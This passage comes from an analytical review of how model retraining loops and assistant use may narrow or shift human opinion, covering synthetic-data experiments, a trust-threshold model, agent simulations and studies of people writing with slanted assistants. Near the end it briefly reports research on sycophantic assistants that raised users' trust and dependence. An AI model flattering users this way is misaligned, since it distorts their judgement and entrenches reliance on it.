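The classifier learned from human-written articles, but the models' text got worse over the rounds. In the continued runs, the text's quality fell from 2.54 to 2.25 on a scale where 3 means clean text. Some of the apparent move to the right could therefore come from the classifier mislabeling poor prose.

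The schedule doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so the left-leaning share would have fallen in the same way if the model had served those readers perfectly. The experiment can therefore show the effect of losing a group's data, but not whether people would leave. The effect of the lost data seems small. In a further test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58 percent to 74.0 percent with the schedule, and to 74.6 percent when the shares stayed fixed and only the openings were new.

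Wang and colleagues also ran the loop with DPO, training the model to prefer whichever continuation a quality detector scored higher. The right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1 to 61.3 percent, and the writing improved. In another variant, where a second model wrote half of the synthetic text, the right-leaning share still rose, but more slowly, from 61.6 to 71.8 percent. When the model's own text made up only a fifth, the right-leaning share jumped from 60.5 to 69.9 percent in the first round and then drifted down to 67.4 percent.

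Gaps in performance shrank instead as models trained on their own solutions, mainly because the models became less accurate overall. The groups compared here were easy and hard mathematics problems, taken from Chinese school exams and international olympiads.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compared how well models identified the occupations of men and women from short biographies. With repeated training on human-written text, the gap between men and women stayed at about 11 to 13 points. With synthetic text, it generally grew over the iterations, reaching about 14 to 20 points depending on the method. Most of this growth happened before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly, so a developer who watched only overall scores would have noticed late.

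### Traits that persist without growing

A broader test mostly did not find the pattern suggested by the news experiment, in which a loop amplifies whatever lean it starts with. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about the chip company Nvidia, and cynicism about human nature. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Each model then wrote the training data for its successor, which usually started again from the original model. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

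The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials on free-form documents, which imitate text a developer might collect from the web. Fine-tuning on answers to users' questions gave similar results. Small changes in the setup could stop the growth. A model seeded with 24 examples of superstitious optimism grew more superstitious over the cycles, but with 26 examples the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When each generation produced several hundred examples or more, the trait stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles.

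This is evidence against the constant lean toward likely answers assumed in the earlier calculations. If every generation raised the odds to the power 1.1, a trait would not hold steady for 20 cycles. But Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if its score rose by at least 15 points at the fourth cycle or later, so they could have missed slower growth. A steady trait can also affect people, because readers have a long time to move toward a slant that the model keeps for 20 generations. The public and the model met at 63 percent in this way in an earlier example.

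Traits grew much more reliably under DPO when each model started from the previous one. In that design, the simulated users always preferred the newest model's answer to the original model's. Some runs ended at an extreme version of the trait. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model in each cycle, traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

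DPO therefore amplified a trait in one study and not in the other, probably because Roe and colleagues rewarded resemblance to the latest model, while Wang and colleagues rewarded fluent text. In both studies, a lean grew more when each model started from the previous one.

Strong traits also damaged the text. Some superstitious models wrote little but lucky emojis, and under DPO the sentences became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues think this naturally limits the process, since a developer would probably notice the damage. A moderate political slant in fluent prose would be harder to spot.

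Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest convergence. Roe and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2's political bias grew over training cycles. For an undergraduate thesis in political science, *Recursive Artificial Intelligence Training and the Homogenization of Discourse*, Hemesath (2026) retrained an open model five times on its own answers to 1,000 prompts. Later answers were more alike in vocabulary and format, and acquired footnotes and institutional affiliations. But these are similarities of style, and a model could write every answer as an academic article while still arguing for both sides.

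### Counting the same evidence twice

None of these experiments includes people who change their minds. Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the lock-in hypothesis, model such people mathematically and argue that people and assistants treat each other as independent sources when they are not.

Suppose a commuter estimates from a single traffic count how much a road charge would reduce congestion. The assistant learns her estimate and later repeats it to her. If she trusts the assistant fully and doesn't realize the estimate is her own, she becomes as confident as if she had seen two counts. The assistant learns her new confidence and passes it back. After ten exchanges, she is as confident as someone who has seen eleven independent counts.

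The model has one assistant and *N* − 1 people, who talk only to the assistant. In every round, each person takes a new, noisy measurement of an unknown quantity. A person's *private belief* is the average of their own measurements, $\hat\mu$. Their *aggregate belief*, $\hat\nu$, also takes the assistant's belief into account. Each belief has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which serves as its confidence. Let *p* be the precision of the private belief, *q* that of the aggregate belief, and *Q* and *V* the precision and value of the assistant's belief. A person who gives the assistant trust $w_P$ then updates as follows:

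$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+w_P\,Q_t,\qquad \hat\nu_{t+1}=\frac{p_{t+1}\,\hat\mu_{t+1}+w_P\,Q_t\,V_t}{q_{t+1}}$$

The assistant combines everyone's aggregate beliefs in the same way, giving each person trust $w_A$. (The paper uses λ for both trust weights.) A trust of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

Now follow some confidence around the loop. If everyone's precision rises by one unit, the assistant's rises by (*N* − 1)$w_A$. Each person then adds $w_P$ times that amount to their own. A round trip therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)$w_A w_P$, and the critical condition is

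$$(N-1)\,w_A\,w_P>1$$

When the number of people multiplied by the trust in each direction is below 1, the confidence that people and the assistant pass back to each other shrinks each round, and new evidence eventually outweighs it. Above 1, that confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round, so later measurements have almost no effect. With 100 people and an assistant, trust of 0.11 in each direction gives 1.21, which is above the threshold, while trust of 0.09 gives 0.81, which is below it.

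Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability that anyone's belief converges to the truth is zero above the threshold and one otherwise. The paper states the theorem for the private belief $\hat\mu$, which can't be right, because the average of a person's own independent measurements approaches the truth whatever the assistant does. The proof in the appendix is about the aggregate belief $\hat\nu$, for which the theorem makes sense.

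The final belief can be wrong but still very close to the truth. The paper's update rule implies that it is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the earliest counting most. The table shows the typical permanent error for 100 people as a fraction of the typical error in one measurement by one person. These figures are calculated from the rule and do not appear in the paper.

| Trust in each direction | Multiplier per round trip | Typical permanent error |
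|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

At a trust of 0.11, the group ends up about as accurate as if it had used only 21 rounds of measurements. Even with much greater trust, it settles close to the average of the first measurements, which is a good estimate for 100 people. The serious danger comes from errors that people share. If the first 100 commuters all read the same misleading article, averaging does not remove the mistake, and the loop makes it permanent. The model assumes independent errors, so it does not cover this case.

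The threshold is also harder to cross than it looks. Having *N* in the millions guarantees that a public is above it only if the assistant adds up everyone's confidence. If the assistant averages instead, giving each person trust 1/(*N* − 1), the condition becomes $w_P>1$, so people would have to give the assistant's belief more weight than its stated confidence justifies. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow.

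The model is about false agreement more than narrowing, because the quantity has one true value and everyone ends up close to the same answer both above and below the threshold. It suits the question of how much a charge would cut traffic better than the question of whether the city should charge drivers, since people who agree on the traffic forecast may still disagree about the policy.

### A hundred agents and one authority

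Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with language models, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as members of the public and another copy as an authority. The agents started with opinions from Reddit's *Change My View* forum, where people post views and invite others to challenge them. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier.

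In each round, an agent told the authority its belief, the authority replied after reading what other agents believed, and the agent updated its belief. Another model scored every belief from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group's beliefs converged near 0.1 or near 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting distributions gave similar results. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

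The prompts push the agents strongly toward this outcome. They describe the agent as keen to update, tell it that the authority has expertise, and describe its level of trust with phrases such as "moderately high". They also forbid it to call the issue complex and require an unambiguous stance. In one published exchange, an agent believed that Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. The authority praised her resilience, and the agent, with only "slightly elevated" trust, reversed its position in a single step, which few people would do with a strongly held view.

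The authority's instructions also favour convergence. It had to choose one of the existing beliefs to represent its own, so it could not introduce a view that nobody held, which resembles the chance losses described earlier. If 100 agents copied one another at random, an even split between two views would last about 139 rounds on average, and the Ginsburg run lasted 200 rounds. Agreement by the end would be unsurprising even if the authority favoured no side, but random copying alone would not explain why the groups always ended near an extreme.

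The authority was also never retrained, and the agents' beliefs reached it only through its prompt. A real developer's model would learn from many sources, and the update would take weeks or months to reach users. The agents also received no new information from outside, whereas in the mathematical model everyone takes a fresh measurement every round. Qiu and colleagues list this lack of new evidence as a limitation. They also looked for narrowing in real chat logs, which a later section examines.

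Simulated people can change their minds at the speed the prompt suggests, so this experiment can't show how fast real people would converge. It shows only that a single source that everyone trusts, and that draws on nothing but what they already think, can bring simulated people to agreement when their opinions are written in natural language, not just represented in equations.

### Several models to choose from

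The trust model and the agent simulation both give everyone the same assistant. Törnberg and colleagues, whose partisan feedback experiment appeared earlier, instead simulated users who choose between competing models, which then learn from the users who choose them. They based the users' choices on an experiment with people. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Seventy-one percent of all participants went back to a model they had preferred before.

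The simulation bases the models' responses to feedback on results from fine-tuning real models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different users, whose feedback pushed the models further apart, and this sorted the users more strongly. Combining all users' feedback broke this cycle, and penalizing models for moving too far from the starting model weakened it. The loop therefore produced several diverging models, whereas Qiu and colleagues' loop produced one consensus.

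Further fine-tuning tests show that the number of raters and the strength of training both affect how quickly a model's two partisan copies diverge. When the number of simulated users rating each question rose from 10 to 50, the share of unseen questions on which the copies disagreed rose from 20.6 to 32.9 percent, although the users' views were no more extreme. The strength of training mattered more. For the model whose copies diverged most, gentler training reduced disagreement to 3.1 percent of questions, compared with 40.9 percent in the main experiment. Most of the effect in that model also carried over to subjects that the feedback had not covered.

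A single assistant can also keep groups' opinions apart if it answers them differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mixture of examples, each stating the user's party. Mistral 7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while another model did so for only 3 to 4 percent. They ran this test once per model. The result matters for the last section's drift equations, in which the minority disappeared because everyone saw the same outputs.

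The simulation assumes that users notice political differences between models and switch because of them. Nobody has yet shown this, and Törnberg and colleagues treat it as an open question. Like their fine-tuning experiment, the simulation tracks the models, not the public's opinions. Two models could each make their own audience more uniform while the public as a whole became more divided.

### Simulated people and real ones

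In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users can stand in for people. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier for the PRISM collection, and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's earlier profile.

The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. They were much worse at reproducing a particular person's preferences, and matched people's choices far less consistently than people matched their own earlier ones. They brought up different topics, and their conversations developed differently over several turns. They were also more influenced by an answer's position on the screen and far more alike than the people they imitated.

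These failures matter more for opinion loops than for ranking chatbots, because a ranking depends on the average user, while narrowing depends on the minority whose opinions are far from the average. Simulated publics seem to lose those differences. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that the variety of opinions in such simulations depends heavily on how researchers write the personas and arrange the interactions. The film-opinion agents in the first section were just as sensitive to personas.

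A loop would look safer than it is if the simulated public starts out too uniform, because there is less variety to lose, and more dangerous than it is if the agents change their opinions too easily. These errors may not cancel out, and correcting for them requires knowing how much real readers change their opinions after reading a model's answer.

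## Experiments on people exposed to model output

The theories assume that reading a model's output changes what people write, what they believe and how they rate later answers. Experiments on people can measure how large these changes are. A typical experiment gives some randomly chosen people an assistant and compares them with people who work alone. Many such experiments measure only whether the average opinion moved. This does not show whether opinions narrowed, because everyone can move the same distance along a scale and stay as divided as before.

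### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to discuss whether social media is good for society, in a reply of at least five sentences to a post on an imitation of Reddit. A control group of 507 people wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the researchers used hidden prompts to make it argue that social media is good (for 508 people) or bad (for 491).

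Other people then judged each sentence. Compared with the control group, writers were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good if they had the positive assistant, or that it is bad if they had the negative one. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by 0.29, or half a standard deviation, in its own direction.

Convenience explained some of this shift. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without using a suggestion, and about a quarter of them accepted none. Few noticed the slant. Only 30 percent thought the suggestions were unbalanced when they opposed the writer's own view, and 10 percent did when they supported it.

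*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later experiment with an opinionated assistant, suggests that such tools influence people by shifting them from searching their own memory for ideas to evaluating and elaborating the ideas on the screen. People can then write, in their own words, an argument they would not have thought of themselves.

Readers may also misjudge the opinions of someone who writes with AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion by how readers perceive the writer and their opinions, not by changes in the text. By that definition, a letter about road charges written with AI help could misrepresent its author even if the author approved every sentence.

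### The average and the range

Jakesch and colleagues report how far the average post moved, but not whether the posts became more alike. The same average shift could leave the spread of opinions narrower, unchanged or wider. If every writer moved 0.29 toward the assistant's side, the spread would stay the same. If every writer instead moved a fixed fraction of the way to the assistant's position, the people who disagreed most would move furthest and the spread would narrow. The control group's sentences averaged about −0.1 and the positive assistant's suggestions about 0.8, so that fraction would be about a third, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.58 to about 0.4.

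In the records of accepted suggestions, people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text than people who disagreed. Supporters may therefore have moved further toward the assistant's end of the scale while opponents did not move, which would widen the range of opinions instead of narrowing it. The data are public, so anyone could check which happened.

The range also depends on whether everyone uses the same assistant. If half the public wrote with the positive assistant and half with the negative one, and opinion within each half stayed as spread out as before, the two halves would be 0.58 apart. The variance of all posts would be 25 percent higher than the variance within either half. An experiment could correctly show that each assistant moves its users, but that would not be evidence of narrowing.

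### Texts that resemble one another

Measuring the range of opinions directly requires many people to write on the same subject. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the original GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any.

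Both models supplied about a third of the text. Another model then reduced each essay to its key points, about seven on average, and a clustering program merged nearly identical points.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Percent of key points that are distinct, strict merging | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| Percent of key points that are distinct, loose merging | 54 | 51 | 49 |

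Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those people wrote alone, and contained 3 to 9 percent fewer distinct points, depending on how readily the program counted similar points as the same. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone, so having a model available did not by itself narrow the range.

Padmakumar and He trace the difference to InstructGPT's less varied suggestions, which they attribute to human feedback. But the two models differ in all of their post-training, and in the Olmo models discussed in the last section, fine-tuning on example answers removed more diversity than preference training did. The significance test for similarity also treats the essays as independent, although 38 people wrote them all, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

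In this experiment, the sentences that writers typed themselves were equally varied whether or not they used a model. The narrowing came from the text the model wrote and would probably have disappeared if the writers had stopped using the tool. This is some evidence against the idea that people absorb a model's views and repeat them unaided, though the writers spent only 15 minutes on an essay and so had little time to absorb any.

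Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar effect in fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and let about two thirds of them request opening ideas from GPT-4, some only one and others up to five. Of those who could request ideas, 88 percent did. Each story was scored from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembled the others in its group, and this score rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small, but the scores of the stories that people wrote alone covered a range of only 8.1 points. Story quality improved most among people who scored low on a separate creativity test, while the stories of the most creative people were rated about the same with or without help.

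Not all such research finds a loss. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of work on creativity, cites a finding that working with a model made individuals more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, where they became stuck on its suggestions. It concludes that no single mechanism explains the results. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that the outcome depends on how a person and a model divide the work. Most of this evidence concerns stories and ideas, where people have less at stake in what they borrow than they do with political arguments.

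### What people believe afterwards

People may write something because it is easy to write, even if their attitudes haven't changed, so Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task whether social media is good for society. In the control group, 35 percent said yes and 33 percent said no. Among people who had used the positive assistant, 45 percent said yes. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the effect on the posts. The negative assistant had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

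A ten-point shift matters in an election but hardly changes the range of opinion. The control group's answers (yes, no and undecided) were almost equally common, so the effective number of opinions was 3.0. When "yes" rose to 45 percent, that number would have fallen to 2.9 if the other two answers lost equal shares.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. The survey therefore compares groups and cannot show how any one person's views changed. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided, and a commercial assistant that presents both sides of the argument would presumably move people less in a single conversation.

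A model's effect also depends on whether it agrees with what people already think. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested gender stereotypes in four online experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that fitted their first impression. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 more with recommendations they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers had chosen the recommended traits in advance. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions around traits the researchers supplied.

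Recommendations that matched the stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than at the start. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes removed the original bias and even reversed it, but had less influence than the matching ones. The contradicting recommendations had more influence when they came with explanations from GPT-3.5 than with a bare list of traits.

A model can therefore pull people away from a common view, which would widen the range of opinion at first. But if people also accept popular views more readily than unpopular ones on public questions, a model that gave both equal time would still strengthen the popular one. This may not be the case, because snap judgments of strangers' faces are much easier to change than a commuter's view on road charges.

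### One pass round the loop

All of these experiments start with a finished model. Of these, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closest to running the whole loop on humans, because they also built the model from people's answers and then showed its output to new people. Their experiments, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 1,401 participants in total.

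In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" for 53 percent. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65 percent of new sets as sad.

Fifty new people then judged 300 sets. For each one they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their mind. Before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, they answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the classifier, their first answers were "sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they were learning to answer as it did rather than copying it.

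To see whether people would have the same effect on one another, Glickman and Sharot ran the chain again with 50 people in the classifier's place, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. When another 50 people saw those answers, their own judgments did not drift (51.5 percent, against 50.6 before).

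People's beliefs about the source of an answer also affected how often they changed their own. When the other answer differed from theirs, people switched on 33 percent of trials if it came from the classifier and on 11 percent if it came from a person. Glickman and Sharot then swapped the labels. People who believed the classifier's answers came from a person switched on 17 percent of trials, and those who believed people's answers came from an AI switched on 32 percent. In both groups, first answers still drifted toward "sad", reaching about 55 percent "sad" in the last block. If opinions work the same way, model text that circulates under a person's name would influence readers less than text they know came from a model, but it would still influence them.

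### Why the classifier exaggerated

The classifier amplified a 3-point bias in its training labels to 15 points. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained it on other labels with the same small bias.

| Training labels | Percent "sad" in the labels | Percent "sad" in the classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 3 percent switched to "sad" | 53 | 53 |
| The first group's answers | 53 | 65 |
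| Random, with a 3-point lean | 53 | 100 |

The classifier exaggerated the lean more when the labels were noisier. If the picture is unrelated to the label, the best guess is always the more common label, so a classifier trained on random labels answers "sad" every time. The first group's answers were right 63 percent of the time, so they contained a lot of noise.

This explanation limits how far the result applies to chat assistants. The classifier had to give one answer per picture, whereas a language model that reproduced the proportions in its data would answer "sad" 53 percent of the time and exaggerate nothing. Real assistants fall somewhere in between, since developers often set them to favour likely answers. The same reasoning suggests that exaggeration would be worst on questions where little in the prompt predicts the answer, such as a question about road charges with no information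 about the person asking.

### Dots and financial managers

In a second experiment, 120 people watched dots move across a screen and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms: one accurate, one noisy, and one that overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. The researchers wrote the algorithms' answers directly into the program, so this experiment tested only the algorithms' influence on people. Participants had to decide how much weight to give an algorithm before they saw its estimate, so they could not copy it.

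After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 at the start. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with that algorithm for five blocks, the bias reached about 5 points. The accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People with smaller errors also tend to agree more, so an accurate source probably narrows the range of answers too, though few would object to that. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

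The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85 percent of the time. One hundred participants saw photographs of six people of different sexes and races and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made the choices again. The share who chose the White man rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

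Glickman and Sharot give the shares for all six faces, so the change in range can be calculated as well as the shift. The effective number of choices fell from 5.4 to 5.1 in the exposed group and stayed at 5.6 in the control group. The range narrowed because the generator favoured the choice that was already most common. If its pictures had mostly shown Black men, whom participants chose least often, the same influence would have widened the range at first.

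The three experiments also give rough values for *k*, which in the equations for drifting preferences is the fraction of the distance that people move toward a model.

| Task | People before | People after | Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, percent "sad" (last block) | 49.9 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 75 percent |
| Dots, points too high | 0.6 | 2.7 | 25.0 | 8 percent |
| Managers, percent choosing the White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 85 | 11 percent |

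The earlier examples used shifts of 1 percent or 10 percent per round of retraining. People in these experiments shifted by that much within one session, and by far more in the faces task. But they were guessing from half-second glimpses and had no reason to defend their first answers.

None of these tasks involves an opinion on a contested question. The face and dot tasks have correct answers, and the choice of a financial manager is a guess about a fact, influenced by a stereotype. The process also ran for only one round, from people to the classifier to new people, and Glickman and Sharot never retrained the classifier on the new people's answers.

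This result can't be extrapolated to further rounds. The classifier made the first group's lean five times larger. If it did the same to the last group's lean of 11 points, it would answer "sad" to every set, including sets of plainly happy faces, and people would probably notice and stop trusting it. In the loops between language models described in the last section, most traits held steady or faded over repeated rounds, so the first round is a poor guide to later ones even when no people are involved.

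### How long the change lasts

Jakesch and colleagues, Allan and colleagues, and Glickman and Sharot all measured the effect in the same session as the exposure, while developers retrain models over weeks or months. Glickman and Sharot call for research on whether the bias lasts. Their data contain a hint that it might not, because new participants in the faces task leaned slightly toward "sad" at first but lost that lean within a few blocks of practicing on their own.

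A shift in opinion that fades can still matter if people keep using the assistant. Suppose that every week the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between a user's opinion and its own position, and that some of the user's total shift fades before the next week. If half fades, the user settles 9 percent of the way toward the assistant's position. If only a tenth fades, the user settles 47 percent of the way. The two users would look identical at the end of the first session, but a second survey one week later, with no exposure in between, would distinguish them. For studying narrowing, that survey would be more useful than a larger sample on the first day.

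### Ratings after exposure

The link from exposure to later ratings has the least direct evidence. Wei and colleagues let users' preferences drift toward the model in their equations. They support this assumption with findings that assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text, that slanted assistants shift opinions, and that AI-assisted work is more uniform. These findings are about writing or belief, and none shows that people who have used a model for some time choose differently between two new answers.

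The financial manager experiment has the right design, since people chose from a set before and after exposure and a control group did the same. Under the choice rule from the section on curation, exposure raised the reward for White men over White women by 0.26, slightly more than the gap of 0.2 that turned a 60–40 split into 92–8 after ten rounds of retraining. But participants chose what they thought was likely rather than what they preferred, and a rater who learns that most managers in a model's pictures are White men may still prefer a different picture.

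*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it, and increased their trust in the model, their preference for it and their dependence on it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines how users evaluate sycophantic assistants in everyday tasks, with 200 people who discussed opinions and 198 who revised emails with an assistant's feedback. People's opinions of an assistant don't show whether their taste in answers has drifted. Measuring drift would require giving two groups different models for some weeks and then having both rate the same new answers. Still, people who trust a flattering model will presumably return to it and so supply more of its next ratings.

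Ratings can favour a narrower set of texts even if nobody's taste changes. In the experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. They scored stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas 8 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story seemed. But the assisted stories were also more alike. Each rater read only six stories, too few to notice that many others had similar plots. A developer who kept only the best-rated stories for training would therefore collect more of the assisted ones, and the training set would be more uniform.

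## What records of deployed chatbots show

A change too slow to see in one laboratory session might show up in a year of real conversations. Qiu and colleagues, whose trust model and simulated agents were discussed earlier, looked for such a change in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They asked whether the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time, and whether variety fell faster when the site replaced a model with a newer version. Their results are mixed, and even the clearest have several possible explanations.

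### Measuring variety in a year of messages

WildChat's collectors offered free access to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to users who agreed to share their conversations. The release that Qiu and colleagues analysed has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most came from programs using the site to access the model for free.

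They then had Llama 3.1 8B list the concepts in each conversation as short phrases, such as "climate change". This produced 5,446,744 concepts. A clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom, broader clusters above them and a root that contains everything. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and most of the tests use only these *value-laden* concepts.

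The main measure is *lineage diversity*. Draw two concepts *u* and *v* at random from the messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has $|T|$ concepts and that cluster has $|T_{uv}|$, then

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where the average is over random pairs. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. "Congestion charge" and "fuel tax" might share a cluster of 100, which gives a ratio of 100. "Congestion charge" and "baptism" meet only at the root, which gives a ratio of 1. If both draws are "congestion charge", the ratio is 10,000.

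| Random pairs of concepts | Average ratio | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half unrelated, half in one cluster of 100 | 50.5 | 0.57 |
| All in one cluster of 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 99 percent unrelated, 1 percent the same concept | 101 | 0.50 |
| All the same concept | 10,000 | 0.00 |

The third and fourth rows score the same, although everybody in the third writes about transport taxes and almost everybody in the fourth writes about something different. Exact repeats have so much weight because the measure averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, one exact repeat in about 2,300 pairs would lower the score to 0.5. Lineage diversity could therefore fall just because an election or a scandal led more users to mention the same name.

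### Trends and version switches

Over the year, the lineage diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant, but for GPT-3.5-turbo a related measure based on depth in the tree fell. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but they doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts. When they restored the suspected program traffic, support for their hypotheses got stronger. Programs don't hold opinions, so the measure evidently responds to things other than changes in people's opinions.

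To test the effect of new versions, they used a *regression kink design*, which fits one curve to the data before a switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes at the switch. The reasoning is that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend on that date points to the new model. They had enough data for three switches, two to the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and one to the January 2024 preview of GPT-4. An earlier GPT-4 switch fell in a gap of about four months when the site recorded no GPT-4 conversations.

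On the main measure, the slope of the diversity trend decreased at all three switches. The paper's abstract calls these changes "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a change of slope, so diversity could have kept rising more slowly. The result for the June 2023 switch held on every alternative measure. The result for the January 2024 switch of GPT-3.5-turbo was significant on only two of six measures, and on one of the others the trend turned upward.

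Qiu and colleagues also followed individual users, to check that the results weren't due to a change in who used the site. For the 1 percent who used the site most, they estimated how each user's diversity changed with the number of version switches so far, controlling for the user's identity, the date, and the language and length of conversations, among other things. All six estimates were negative, meaning that diversity fell as switches accumulated.

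| Measure of a user's diversity | p-value | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | 0.50 | 197 |
| Lineage diversity, program traffic removed | 0.35 | 272 |
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | 0.07 | 181 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden concepts | 0.98 | 272 |
| Entropy of topics, value-laden concepts | 0.035 | 227 |
| Share of topics two conversations don't have in common | 0.030 | 227 |

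Only the last two p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither would be significant after a strict correction for six tests, which would require about 0.008, though that correction is too harsh for six measures of the same messages. Because the measures share the same messages, six negative signs are also much weaker evidence than six independent studies that agreed. The two significant effects also look small. The regression output suggests that Qiu and colleagues rescaled these measures to a standard deviation of 1. If so, each version switch was associated with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

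### What else could explain the fall

Lineage diversity measures the variety of topics rather than opinions. One user might ask for the best case for a congestion charge and another for the best case against it. Both messages contain the concept "congestion charge", so their lineage diversity is 0, although the effective number of opinions is 2. Conversely, a public that agreed about a hundred different subjects would score high. The extraction step also adds some noise, because its instructions cover related concepts as well as stated ones. In the worked example, a user asks about "reality shifting", and the extracted concepts include "conspiracy theory" and "supernatural phenomenon", which the user never mentioned.

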